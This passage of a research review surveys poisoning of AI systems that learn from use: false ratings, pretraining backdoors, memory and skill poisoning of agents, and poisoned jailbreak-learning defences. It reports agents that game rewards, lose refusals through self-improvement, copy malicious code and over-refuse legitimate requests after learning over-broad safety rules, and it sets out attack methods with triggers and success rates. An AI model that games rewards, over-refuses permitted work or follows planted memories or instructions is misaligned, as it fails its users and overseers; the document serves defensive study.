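The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, which are what most people ask chatbots. Hillel and colleagues tried up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40 per cent poisoned, and the model still reverted to its original answers. It repeated the attacker's claims in 16 per cent of answers only when half of a 10,000-example dataset was poisoned. An attacker who could edit the training data directly got a false claim into 93 per cent of open answers, so having to work through ratings makes the attack much less effective.

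The results under DPO were also weak. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to those under KTO, but 11 per cent under DPO is far below the 51 and 65 per cent under KTO. The DPO results show that the weakness occurs with more than one training method, though this evidence suggests that the choice of method matters a lot.

Insecure code is the exception, and the more worrying case for products like Cursor's. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. Zephyr had presumably seen plenty of code that skips the security check, so the ratings only had to make it prefer such code. False ratings may therefore reinforce a model's existing harmful habits more easily than they change its knowledge.

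The attack also worked when clean examples far outnumbered poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent with no poisoned examples. This was again a multiple-choice test. Still, one person could rate 100 answers in a day unless the provider capped each user's contributions.

Some training loops avoid the problem by not relying on people's opinions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which a model writes several answers to a question and a fixed rule scores them, for example by checking a sum. This leaves no ratings to falsify, although other researchers have poisoned GRPO in a setting where untrusted computers produced the answers. Fixed rules suit tasks whose results a program can check. Developers cannot use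 them to judge whether an explanation was clear or a refund was fair, which is the sort of information companies collect ratings to obtain.

### Why counts can matter more than shares

Margiotta and colleagues found in their earlier analysis that reducing the share of data an attacker could reach protected the learner well. But in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, an attacker with 1 per cent of the ratings did considerable damage. The most thorough evidence on how much the attacker's share matters comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, when it learns from huge quantities of text.

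Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

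A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for any model, but 250 worked for all of them. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If success had depended on their share of the text, the attacker would have needed over 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to a learning loop. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

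A likely reason is that most clean data doesn't involve the trigger. If a phrase never occurs in honest text, the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence of what should follow it, however much honest text it is trained on. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result: every false rating shifts the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other matters and doesn't counteract the shift. In Margiotta and colleagues' model, by contrast, honest and poisoned labels affect the same few weights.

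How well the shop's assistant is protected depends on what the attacker wants to change. A gang that wants refunds for cracked kettles has to outweigh every honest complaint about kettles, but one that wants refunds for an obscure lamp may have no honest complaints to outweigh, however many the shop receives in total. A rule that tolerates up to 1 per cent of bad data would therefore become less safe as the shop grew, because 1 per cent would be a larger number of complaints.

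The share of data that is poisoned may still matter. Rando and Tramèr reported that their attack needed to poison 5 per cent of the comparisons, but they varied the amount of poisoned data within a dataset of roughly fixed size, so their experiment cannot show whether the threshold is a share or a count of about 2,100 comparisons.

Souly and colleagues did not show a complete attack either. Their pretrained models were not trained further to become assistants, and when they continued training some models on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic, which took part in the study, adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training data at all, rather than getting in enough of them. A product that trains on its users' conversations removes much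 of that difficulty.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data often fails to dilute poison and can even make it more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

Their main experiment relies on the fact that a language model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists still answered in English. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72 per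 cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

More training doesn't explain the difference. The model gave no German answers when it trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as long, and with 20 times as many poisoned lists, at most 4 per cent of its answers were in German. In datasets of a fixed size, the effect was strongest when about 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all or none of them were.

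Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing lists and the name Michael always occur together, so the data don't show which of them German is linked to. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the name. The link to the task then doesn't show in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve continuing lists. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

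They put this into a simple statistical model. With *P* poisoned and *N* clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

where *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. Then 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give *L* = 3 per cent. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 63 per cent, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76 per cent. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3 per cent. And with only 100 poisoned examples, even 100,000 clean ones bring it to just 6 per cent, so the attacker still needs a minimum number.

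The experiments broadly fit the theoretical model. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the trait. The theoretical model is only a rough guide, though, because it cannot explain why very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data.

The effect also appears when no model is teaching another. A small handwritten-digit classifier trained on 500 poisoned images misread 9.8 per cent of the test digits that carried the trigger and belonged to classes the attacker had not poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images to the training set raised this to 60.5 per cent.

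An experiment by Clarke and colleagues bears more directly on products that learn from rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each under an instruction that openly asked for it. Developers use such instructions so that a model will associate cheating with the request and behave well without it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, against 4.3 per cent before training. When reward hacks made up only a fifth of the data and the rest was the model's own normal answers, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary instruction it was 4.5 per cent, so a tester who did not use the special instruction would have missed the increase.

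A cautious company might train a test copy of its model on a suspicious batch of data and admit the batch if the copy behaves normally. The German lists would pass that test but create a backdoor once the company mixed them with the rest of its data. In a learning loop, the attacker doesn't even have to supply the contrast, because honest users constantly send similar requests without the trigger.

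The finding fits better with Souly and colleagues' work than it first seems to. Every dataset in their fine-tuning experiments contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests without the trigger, each of the latter followed by a refusal, so the contrast was always present. The clean data they varied were ordinary instructions.

The effect's reach in practice is uncertain. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and poisoned data they had built themselves, and they mostly trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. An ordinary user could not have produced the German lists, which came from a specially instructed copy of the same model. Clean data can also weaken the effect again if there is so much of it that most training batches contain no poisoned example. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing names, templates and other marks of origin before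 mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this.

### Commercial loops remain untested

No public study has shown an outsider poisoning a commercial language model through its ordinary feedback system. Hillel and colleagues used open models and say they could not evaluate any safeguards companies may have. Souly and colleagues poisoned a commercial model, but they did so as customers of a fine-tuning service and supplied the whole training file. Cursor's figures measure how well its loop works with its existing users, and the company has not published a test in which some users were attackers. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a failure that occurred without an attacker.

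Outsiders also do not know how much weight companies give to a rating, how many ratings they discard, or whether they limit the number of ratings from each account. These details could determine whether 100 false ratings matter. The attack on Zephyr might work as well as it did in the laboratory if a company trains on raw ratings, but it might fail completely if the company first compares answers across thousands of users.

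Researchers also don't know how long poison would last in a model that changes every few hours. Fendley and colleagues measure persistence, the survival of an attack through further training, separately from its initial success, but most of the experiments on ratings stop after one round. With continued updates, honest data might wear away a backdoor, as further training on clean data did in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the attacker can also keep sending false ratings and check after each release whether they are working. Nobody has published a measurement of which effect is stronger in a language model that learns from its users.

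## Agents that turn experience into memories, rules and skills

An agent can learn without any change to its weights by writing notes about its work and reading them before later tasks. A poisoned lesson in those notes can therefore affect the agent without having to survive further training. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of long-term memory: facts about the user or the surroundings, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures for carrying out tasks. Developers usually call a stored procedure a skill, which can be a page of instructions or a working program.

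### From one episode to a general rule

Suppose the shop's assistant has a memory of this kind. The software saves a record of a conversation about a cracked kettle. The language model then reflects on the conversation by rereading the record, working out what went wrong and writing down a lesson. When another customer reports damage, the software searches the memory for entries that resemble the new request and shows them to the model before it answers.

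The model turns one episode into a general rule when it writes the lesson. Say the customer sent a photograph, the courier had reported dropping the parcel, and a refund was the right decision. The model could write "give a refund when a photograph shows damage and the courier reports a dropped parcel", or just "give a refund when a photograph shows damage". Both rules fit the episode, but the second would also let the gang with the staged photographs collect refunds. The model can't tell from a single episode which details mattered, so it has to guess, and anyone who can influence the guess can influence every later case the rule covers.

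The lesson also hides its origin, because the assistant wrote the rule even though it was based on a customer's complaint. Dash and colleagues point out that agents treat what they retrieve from memory as trusted knowledge, and that usually nothing checks an entry after the model decides to write it and before it is stored. The model that judges the episode therefore also decides what to store from it.

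Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, break the resulting harm into four factors. The chance that a bad lesson makes the agent fail a task is roughly

P(failure) = P(stored) × P(retrieved) × P(applied) × P(wrong for this task)

where each factor assumes the ones before it. If the assistant stores a bad rule 80 per cent of the time, retrieves it for half of all claims, follows it in 90 per cent of those and is wrong in 90 per cent of the cases where it does, it fails on about 32 per cent of claims. A defence can work on any of the four.

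### Harmful lessons without an attacker

An agent can learn a bad rule without anyone deceiving it. The shop's assistant might notice that customers who receive refunds leave five stars, and write itself a note to offer refunds first. Wang and colleagues cite research by Shao and colleagues (2026) in which agents drifted into misaligned behaviour because they relied too heavily on past memories and learned to game their rewards. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which self-improvement made agents less likely to refuse harmful requests, or led them to build insecure tools during ordinary tool creation and reuse. This is the same kind of failure as GPT-4o's flattery, except that the agent stores the bad lesson as text, which staff can read.

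### Sound answers with exaggerated warnings

Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Obsessive Experience Poisoning (OEP), that deliberately leads an agent to learn over-general lessons. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits ten cases in conversation. Each case describes an unusual problem that calls for a method that rarely works on ordinary problems, and warns of disaster if the agent does anything else. A filter that looks for malicious instructions does not catch the cases because they contain none.

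In the medical version, the cases described patients who were harmed because someone had overlooked the more dangerous explanation. The agent concluded that it must always prioritise the condition with the most serious consequences. It then considered a patient with fever, a rash and painful joints after a trip to Vietnam and Cambodia. It recognised that both dengue and chikungunya, the correct answer, fitted the case, but it chose dengue because dengue is more often fatal.

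Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 350 mathematics questions, 350 medical questions and 114 requests that required software tools. The table shows accuracy for an agent built on GPT-4o and for the open-source agent OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4.

| Model and task | No memory | Ordinary learning | Poisoned learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 82.57% | 91.43% | 40.29% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84.29% | 87.14% | 42.86% |
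| GPT-4o, tools | 93.86% | 98.25% | 86.84% |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 96.00% | 98.86% | 28.57% |
| GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.71% | 93.14% | 69.43% |
| GPT-5.4, tools | 98.25% | 100% | 96.49% |

In every row, the poisoned learner did worse than an agent that had never learned anything. In mathematics, learning raised the GPT-4o agent's score by about 9 points, and poisoning then lowered it by 51. Learning therefore raises the average score only if the chance of such an attack is below 8.86/51.14, or about 17 per cent. The GPT-5.4 agent gained less from learning and lost more from poisoning, so its threshold is about 4 per cent.

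The losses on tool tasks were much smaller because the attack there aimed to waste resources. After reading about holidays ruined by hurricanes and blizzards, the agent decided to check the weather before every travel booking, even for an indoor business meeting. The GPT-5.4 agent went from 1.31 steps per request to 3.08, which would raise costs for an operator who pays for each step.

Most of the attack's effect came from the warnings. On mathematics, it affected 59 per cent of answers when the cases included warnings, but only 15 per cent when they contained just the problem and its solution. Summarising the cases as a general rule also increased the effect, from 47 per cent when the agent read the cases directly to 59 per cent.

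However, the cases are only loosely "correct". Eight of the ten were stories in which someone used a standard or inferior method and suffered for it. In one of the published medical cases, the "solution" is a wrong diagnosis that the warning then corrects. The overall message of such a case may be sound, but the agent still reads some wrong answers.

The experiment also made over-generalisation easy. The reflection prompt labelled the cases as incident records, and the agent had to state the single most important principle that would prevent similar failures. The ordinary learner read examples of problems solved successfully, so part of the gap may come from the style of reflection rather than the poison. The attack was weak when the planted cases were a small part of the batch the agent reflected on, and strongest when they were all of it. A shop whose agent reflects once a week on complaints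 from thousands of customers would be harder to mislead than one whose agent writes a lesson after every conversation.

Wang and colleagues tried several defences on the mathematics task. Telling a second model to look for malicious content and flawed reasoning, including special-case rules presented as general principles, reduced the attack's success rate only from 59 to 40 per cent, although it cut the rates of four earlier attacks to below 15 per cent. Having the agent search for a wider range of cases before writing a rule lowered the rate to 37 per cent, and a debate among several agents lowered it to 29 per cent. Both of these measures test whether a lesson applies to other cases, and the lessons from this attack do not.

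### Genuine successes without their conditions

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, two systems that learn only from verified successes by turning records of successful tasks into skills. When they adapted OEP to these systems, it succeeded at most 20.5 per cent of the time.

Their own attack uses only genuine successes. The attacker picks a behaviour that is right in some situations and finds up to 15 successful tasks in which it helped. The attacker can't change the agent's actions or the result of the check, but can add notes that credit the behaviour with the success. Because the selected tasks vary widely, the behaviour looks useful everywhere, and the skill omits the conditions that made it right. For example, two sentences made of the same words usually mean the same thing, but "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" do not. An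 agent that had seen only same-word pairs with matching meanings might learn to compare the words and ignore their order.

The attack's success rates ranged from 17.86 to 95.71 per cent, with both extremes on the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Accuracy on that task fell from 80 to 58 per cent with AutoSkill, which retrieves a skill when it seems relevant, and from 79 to 4 per cent with Trace2Skill, which loads its skills in advance. Because the task has only two possible answers, the Trace2Skill agent did far worse than guessing. The attack did less damage when the agent wrote code for data analysis, where success rates were 31 and 37 per cent.

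The notes were essential to the attack. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the full attack reduced AutoSkill's accuracy to 24 per cent. With genuine successes alone and no notes, accuracy was 96 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the unpoisoned system. The attacker also has to choose which experiences the system learns from. An ordinary customer can't do this, but a contributor to a shared collection of task records might be able to.

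### Skills with a hidden trigger

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) studies a weaker attacker, who can only submit tasks and read the answers. A trusted program turns the records of those tasks into a skill. Some tasks contain a trigger and lead the agent to perform an extra action and explain the rule behind it. Others have no trigger, and the agent does them normally. Because the same pattern appears in many different tasks, the program writes it into the skill as a useful rule.

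Luo and colleagues suggest that this could lead an agent to edit a business's invoice correctly but also replace the payment account with the attacker's. Their experiments used harmless substitutes, such as writing a code into a spreadsheet cell, so they don't show whether a model would learn to redirect money.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed the original task correctly. Averaged over three kinds of task, success rates ranged from 45.6 to 70.6 per cent, depending on the model and the learning system. With the weakest model, the rates were 45.6 and 51.1 per cent on the two systems. Writing the rule directly into the skill file had a success rate of 51.7 per cent, so access to the file would have gained the attacker little. The agent often got the task itself wrong, which lowered all these rates. When it completed a triggered task correctly, it nearly always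 performed the extra action too.

With five triggered records in a batch of 40, the attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time. Twenty raised the rate to 52 per cent, but making all 40 triggered lowered it to 38. Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern in model weights, where clean examples let the model learn which feature the behaviour belonged to. After up to five further updates on clean records, the backdoor still worked 42 to 47 per cent of the time.

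This threat depends on whose records the system combines. If each customer has a separate agent, attackers can poison only their own agent unless they take over someone else's account. But if a shop builds one skill from all its customers' conversations, any customer could try to poison it.

### Coding agents that copy malicious tools

Coding agents often write small tools for themselves and keep them in a library. Before writing a new tool, the agent looks up similar ones to use as examples. Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by publishing malicious tools in a shared library. The agent copies the harmful code into a tool of its own, which it then stores and runs, so the attack works even if the agent never runs the attacker's tool.

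Researchers added eight malicious tools to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 programming tasks. The attacker's code included comments and structure that made it look like a required part of any tool. The models copied it into new tools on 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. Without those comments and that structure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most susceptible model, still copied the code on 11.1 per cent of tasks. When the descriptions of the malicious tools matched one type of task, the highest rate was 86.7 per cent (13 of 15 tasks).

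Wu and colleagues measured these rates under favourable conditions. They chose tasks that suited tool-writing and told the agent to produce a reusable tool each time. DeepSeek's rate was 25.8 per cent on all 500 tasks in the benchmark, compared with 41.8 per cent on the chosen tasks. The harmful code ran in a sealed environment with fake passwords.

Deleting the attacker's tools did not always end the problem, because the agent's own copies could serve as models for more copies. Wu and colleagues describe the spread in the way epidemiologists describe an infection. On average, each infected tool produces

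*ρ* = *c* × *q* × *φ*

infected tools in the next round. Here *q* is how many times the agent retrieves the tool in a round, *c* is the chance that it copies the harmful code when it does, and *φ* is the share of new tools that stay in the library. If the agent retrieves a tool six times, copies it half the time and keeps half the copies, *ρ* is 1.5 and the infection can grow. With two retrievals, *ρ* is 0.5 and it dies out.

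After the researchers removed the planted tools, Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate rose to 68 per cent by the fifth round. DeepSeek copied more readily than most models, but its infection disappeared at once because its tools were too specialised to be retrieved for later tasks, whereas Qwen's general-purpose tools were still retrieved. The formula had wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would last. Wu and colleagues think the copies competed for the few places in each search result.

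The simplest defence was four lines in the agent's standing instructions, telling it to distrust and leave out any code containing instructions to copy it. This cut the main attack's success rate to at most 1.8 per cent. The highest rate in any test was 6.7 per cent, or one task out of 15. Agents completed about as many tasks as before, though they copied harmless helper code up to 11.7 percentage points less often. Attempts to get around the instruction by rewording or disguising the code succeeded at most 1.3 per cent of the time.

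The instruction still works only if the model obeys it, and Wu and colleagues wrote it knowing what the attack looked like. They therefore also propose keeping the agent's new tools out of search results until a curator signs them. That would stop the copies from spreading, but the agent could no longer build on its own work straight away.

### How content gets into memory

Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source agent, using the same language model in both. They placed false content in documents, emails, web pages and other material the agents handled, and tracked four ways it could enter memory. An agent may save something because the text asks it to, because its standing instructions tell it to keep useful information, or because it has to summarise a long session. Hermes can also turn a completed task into a skill.

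For each attack, Dash and colleagues measured how often the agent stored the content and how often stored content changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that succeeded at both steps.

| Route into memory | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the text | An instruction to remember something | 8% | 37% |
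| Request in the text | An instruction that applies once the user agrees to something | 9% | 70% |
| Standing instructions | A false fact that seems worth keeping | 0.5% | 27% |
| Standing instructions | An invented record of a past success | 4% | 26% |
| Summary of a session | A claim repeated in several places | 5% | 59% |
| Completed task | A procedure with a harmful step | – | 36% |

Hermes writes to memory more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent decides to search. Hermes's design makes it better at using its experience but also easier to poison. OpenClaw's more restrictive design presumably makes it miss some useful lessons, though Dash and colleagues did not measure how many.

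They also tested four programs that detect malicious instructions. The best caught 84 per cent of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43 per cent of those that resembled ordinary facts, records or procedures. These programs search for instructions, so they can miss attacks that contain none, such as a false statement about company policy.

All of these results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the choice of model can matter a lot. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacked Hermes running on seven different models, and the success rate ranged from 12 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.6, to 100 per cent. In a separate test, a different program decided what to store and Claude only answered questions using the stored memories. The attack then succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Claude was good at refusing to save suspicious claims but usually accepted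 those already in memory, so it is better to stop the attack before the claim is saved.

### How long poisoned memories last

Many memory systems extract the main points of a conversation, rewrite them and discard the rest, which can destroy an attacker's trigger or separate it from the false claim. MemPoison avoids this by putting the trigger and the claim in a single statement and making the trigger look like a name, since summaries tend to keep names unchanged. With one poisoned entry among about 2,000 honest ones, the attack succeeded on 77 to 95 per cent of questions containing the trigger, across three memory systems and three kinds of agent. Earlier attacks on the same systems succeeded at most 31 per cent of the time.

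Wang and colleagues then ran as many as 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the agent maintained its memory in one of three ways. The table compares the results after 10 and 40 rounds.

| Memory maintenance | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Merging related entries | 96% → 92% | 93% → 81% |
| Updating old entries | 96% → 95% | 94% → 92% |
| Forgetting less important entries | 95% → 90% | 94% → 86% |

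In each case the agent lost more of its legitimate knowledge than of the poison, so waiting for a poisoned entry to fade would be a poor defence. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss from merging to summaries that blurred details or added false ones, which means the agent damaged its own memory without the attacker's involvement.

A poisoned entry with no trigger is less durable. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted one false instruction in something an agent read, then tracked it through five memory systems as the agent did other work. When the agent started with an empty memory and stayed within one field, such as banking or travel, versions of the instruction tuned to each system influenced 9 to 46 per cent of later tasks. When the tasks were mixed and the agent already had a memory of about 50 ordinary conversations, the figure was at most 5.3 per cent. Letta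 was the most affected system on mixed tasks without that history, at about 15 per cent, but its figure was zero with the history.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues measured the rate across ordinary tasks, where genuine memories compete with the false one. The MemPoison tests used questions that contained the trigger, and no genuine memory matches a trigger well. Souly and colleagues' backdoors resisted dilution by clean training text for much the same reason. A low rate per task can also still affect many runs. In Memora, the system behind the 5.3 per cent figure, the instruction influenced at least one later task in 45 per cent of runs.

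### Incidents in products

The clearest evidence of attacks outside the laboratory concerns skills that attackers publish. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills in online marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones, about one in 630. Those skills do harm when an agent runs them as published. In the EVOMAL experiments, agents copied malicious skills into their own tools, but the audit does not show agents doing this.

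Reports of poisoned memories in commercial products are harder to interpret. Dash and colleagues briefly mention "real-world incidents" involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but describe no harm to any user. These incidents could have been criminal attacks or security researchers' demonstrations on live products. Yang and colleagues cite a Microsoft security post from February 2026 about people manipulating AI memory for profit. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions cases in which false information misled Meta's customer support agents, but does not establish that memory played any part.

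None of these papers documents a product that learned a harmful rule or skill from an attacker and then harmed its users. Researchers tested OEP, SkillPoison, the trigger attack and EVOMAL in experiments on benchmark tasks, mostly with open-source agents. Real cases could be hard to recognise, because the agent would have written the harmful rule in its own words, perhaps weeks after the conversation that prompted it, and few current systems record where a memory came from.

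## Defences that learn from the attacks they see

An agent that learns to book travel or edit spreadsheets meets an attacker only occasionally, whereas a defence that learns from attacks uses attackers' attempts as its training data. Such defences are the closest test so far of Jin and Lee's proposal, because developers built them to improve by being attacked.

### A filter that learns from one jailbreak

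Developers often protect a language model with a guard, a classifier that blocks requests it labels harmful. If the guard never changes, a jailbreak that gets past it once will keep working. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken leading defences within hours of their release. They proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will get through and updating the guard quickly each time one does.

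First, somebody has to notice the jailbreak, for example by reviewing the model's answers afterwards. A second language model then writes variants that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things. The developer trains the guard on these variants, mixed with harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six types of jailbreak and three protected models. After the guard had learned from a single example of each type, new jailbreaks of those types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Real attackers change a trick when it stops working, so the researchers also tested altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the guard had seen only simpler ciphers. The success rate of these attacks fell more than 15-fold. Much of the gain came from training on variants of the examples. About 12 per cent of all attacks succeeded when the guard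 trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3 per cent when it had up to 1,000 variants of each type.

The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The test may have underestimated the increase, because its harmless requests came from the same collection as those in the training data. Peng and colleagues said developers should rely on rapid response only if they can find new jailbreaks quickly and each failure does fairly little harm, because a later repair is no help if a single answer can cause a catastrophe. They also warned that attackers who knew how the system learned might design attacks around it.

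Companies have begun to use defences that learn from attacks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted Rapid Response for its stricter safeguards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in production that learns from failures in live traffic with minimal human confirmation.

### Rules written from an agent's failures

*Self-Evolving Defense* (SED) (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons as text, without changing the model's weights. After an agent finishes a task, a second language model, the judge, reads the full record of what the agent did. In the paper's tests, the same model played both roles. If the agent did something harmful, the judge explains what went wrong, and SED turns the explanation into a rule that describes when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond. SED groups related rules under more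 general ones, and before each new task it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. It stores nothing from episodes the judge considers harmless.

Le and colleagues tested SED on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where attackers hide instructions in the emails, messages and files an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 49 per cent of the time without a defence and 0.42 per cent with SED, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. SED also reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, a program that rewrites its jailbreaks in response to the model's answers, from 50 to 7.8 per cent. The best fixed defence reduced it to 35.2 per cent.

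A further test separated the benefit of having rules from the benefit of continuing to learn. Over one long series of X-Teaming attacks on another model, 23.4 per cent succeeded with no defence. That fell to 13.4 per cent when SED stopped learning after the first 100 harmful goals, and to 9.4 per cent when it learned throughout. Most of the improvement came early, but the comparison shows that later attacks also improved the defence, which is better evidence of antifragility than most of the earlier proposals could offer.

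Even without poisoning, SED's rules made the agent worse at harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent misuse. Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, rose from 0 to 5.1 per cent. The agent's score fell from 66.9 to 64.7 per cent, and to 63.1 per cent if SED kept learning during the tasks. Some of the tasks had a legitimate goal but involved a suspicious step, such as paying an investigator through a dark-web site. The judge marked these episodes as harmful, and Le and colleagues found that the resulting rules then blocked similar harmless work.

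### Poison inside a jailbreak

Huang and colleagues attacked Rapid Response through the only input it takes from outsiders, the jailbreaks they submit. Their attacker cannot tamper with the harmless training examples or change any labels. Each submission must still work as a jailbreak, or the developer would have no reason to learn from it. Nelson and colleagues placed a similar restriction on their spam attacker.

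The weak point is the language model that writes the variants, which is open to prompt injection because it reads text from an attacker. The attacker hides an instruction in a working jailbreak, and the model writes harmless text of the attacker's choice instead of variants. The system still labels this text "unsafe", because it is built on the assumption that every variant of a jailbreak is also a jailbreak. The admission step checks only the submission, not the training examples generated from it.

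The researchers rebuilt the system around Llama Guard 4, Meta's open guard model, with 6,000 training examples. Each submission produced about three examples, so an attacker could control about 1 per cent of the training data with 18 poisoned submissions.

The first attack was an availability attack, in which the harmless text shared some feature that the guard would learn to block. When the text consisted of questions about professional law, the guard went on to block 98 per cent of harmless legal questions. The average across five targeted subjects was 78 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for untargeted subjects. Poison in the form of multiple-choice questions made the guard block every multiple-choice question in the test. An attacker could use this to cut off users who ask about a certain subject or mention a competitor's product, and a narrow target makes the damage harder for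 the developer to notice. The published figures conflict for poison aimed at general conversation. A chart shows 39 to 50 per cent of harmless requests blocked with 5 per cent poison, but the introduction gives up to 88 per cent with only 1 per cent.

The integrity attack was harder to design, because the attacker had to make the guard accept harmful requests without adding any examples labelled "safe". Huang and colleagues took harmless requests that mentioned Harry Potter characters, removed the characters and got the remaining text into the training data as "unsafe". The training data then included ordinary requests that lacked the characters and were labelled "unsafe", while every request that mentioned the characters was labelled "safe". The researchers suspect that the guard learned to treat the characters as a sign of safety. When they added a passage about Harry Potter to harmful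 requests, the poisoned guard missed 87 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent for an unpoisoned guard. With a phrase about AI image generation as the trigger, the poisoned guard missed 96 per cent.

The same triggers worked less reliably on jailbreaks, which the guard had been trained specifically to catch. The guard missed 55 per cent of jailbreaks rewritten around Harry Potter. Even so, the result fits what Clarke and colleagues found in language models, where the poison worked because clean data provided a contrast.

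One of the two defences Huang and colleagues tried was a language model that screened submissions for hidden instructions. It missed 10.3 per cent of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate an attacker would need to send about 175 submissions to get 18 through, which is more work but still feasible. Removing only the hidden instruction did not work well either. In 35 per cent of the cases it caught, the screening model deleted the whole submission, and in 56 per cent it left traces of the injection.

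The other defence used Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, to write the variants. It ignored the hidden instructions, and the share of harmless legal questions that the guard blocked fell from 98 per cent to zero. The result is impressive, but it covers only one target and attacks with fixed wording. Huang and colleagues cite other research in which attackers got past SecAlign by adapting their wording.

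Nobody has shown that the attack works on a commercial system. GPT and Claude models refused to write the variants, so the researchers used Google's Gemini, whose safety filters developers can adjust. Anthropic's version may check submissions or variants in ways outsiders cannot see. Before publishing the attack, the researchers informed the organisations they thought it might affect.

### From one injection to an over-broad rule

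*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes a simpler way to poison SED. The attack is real and SED correctly detects it, but what SED learns from it causes the damage. The attacker therefore does not need to deceive the judge or hide anything in a rule.

They used AgentDojo's simulated version of Slack, a workplace chat service. The attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeys, and the judge rightly marks the episode as harmful. SED should then write a rule against changing a channel's members on instructions from untrusted content. But it may write a rule that treats adding people as dangerous no matter who asks. When a user later asks the agent to invite a colleague, SED retrieves the rule and the agent refuses. At the shop, a hidden instruction in a product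 review might get the assistant to change one customer's delivery address, and an overly broad rule would then make it refuse to change anyone's.

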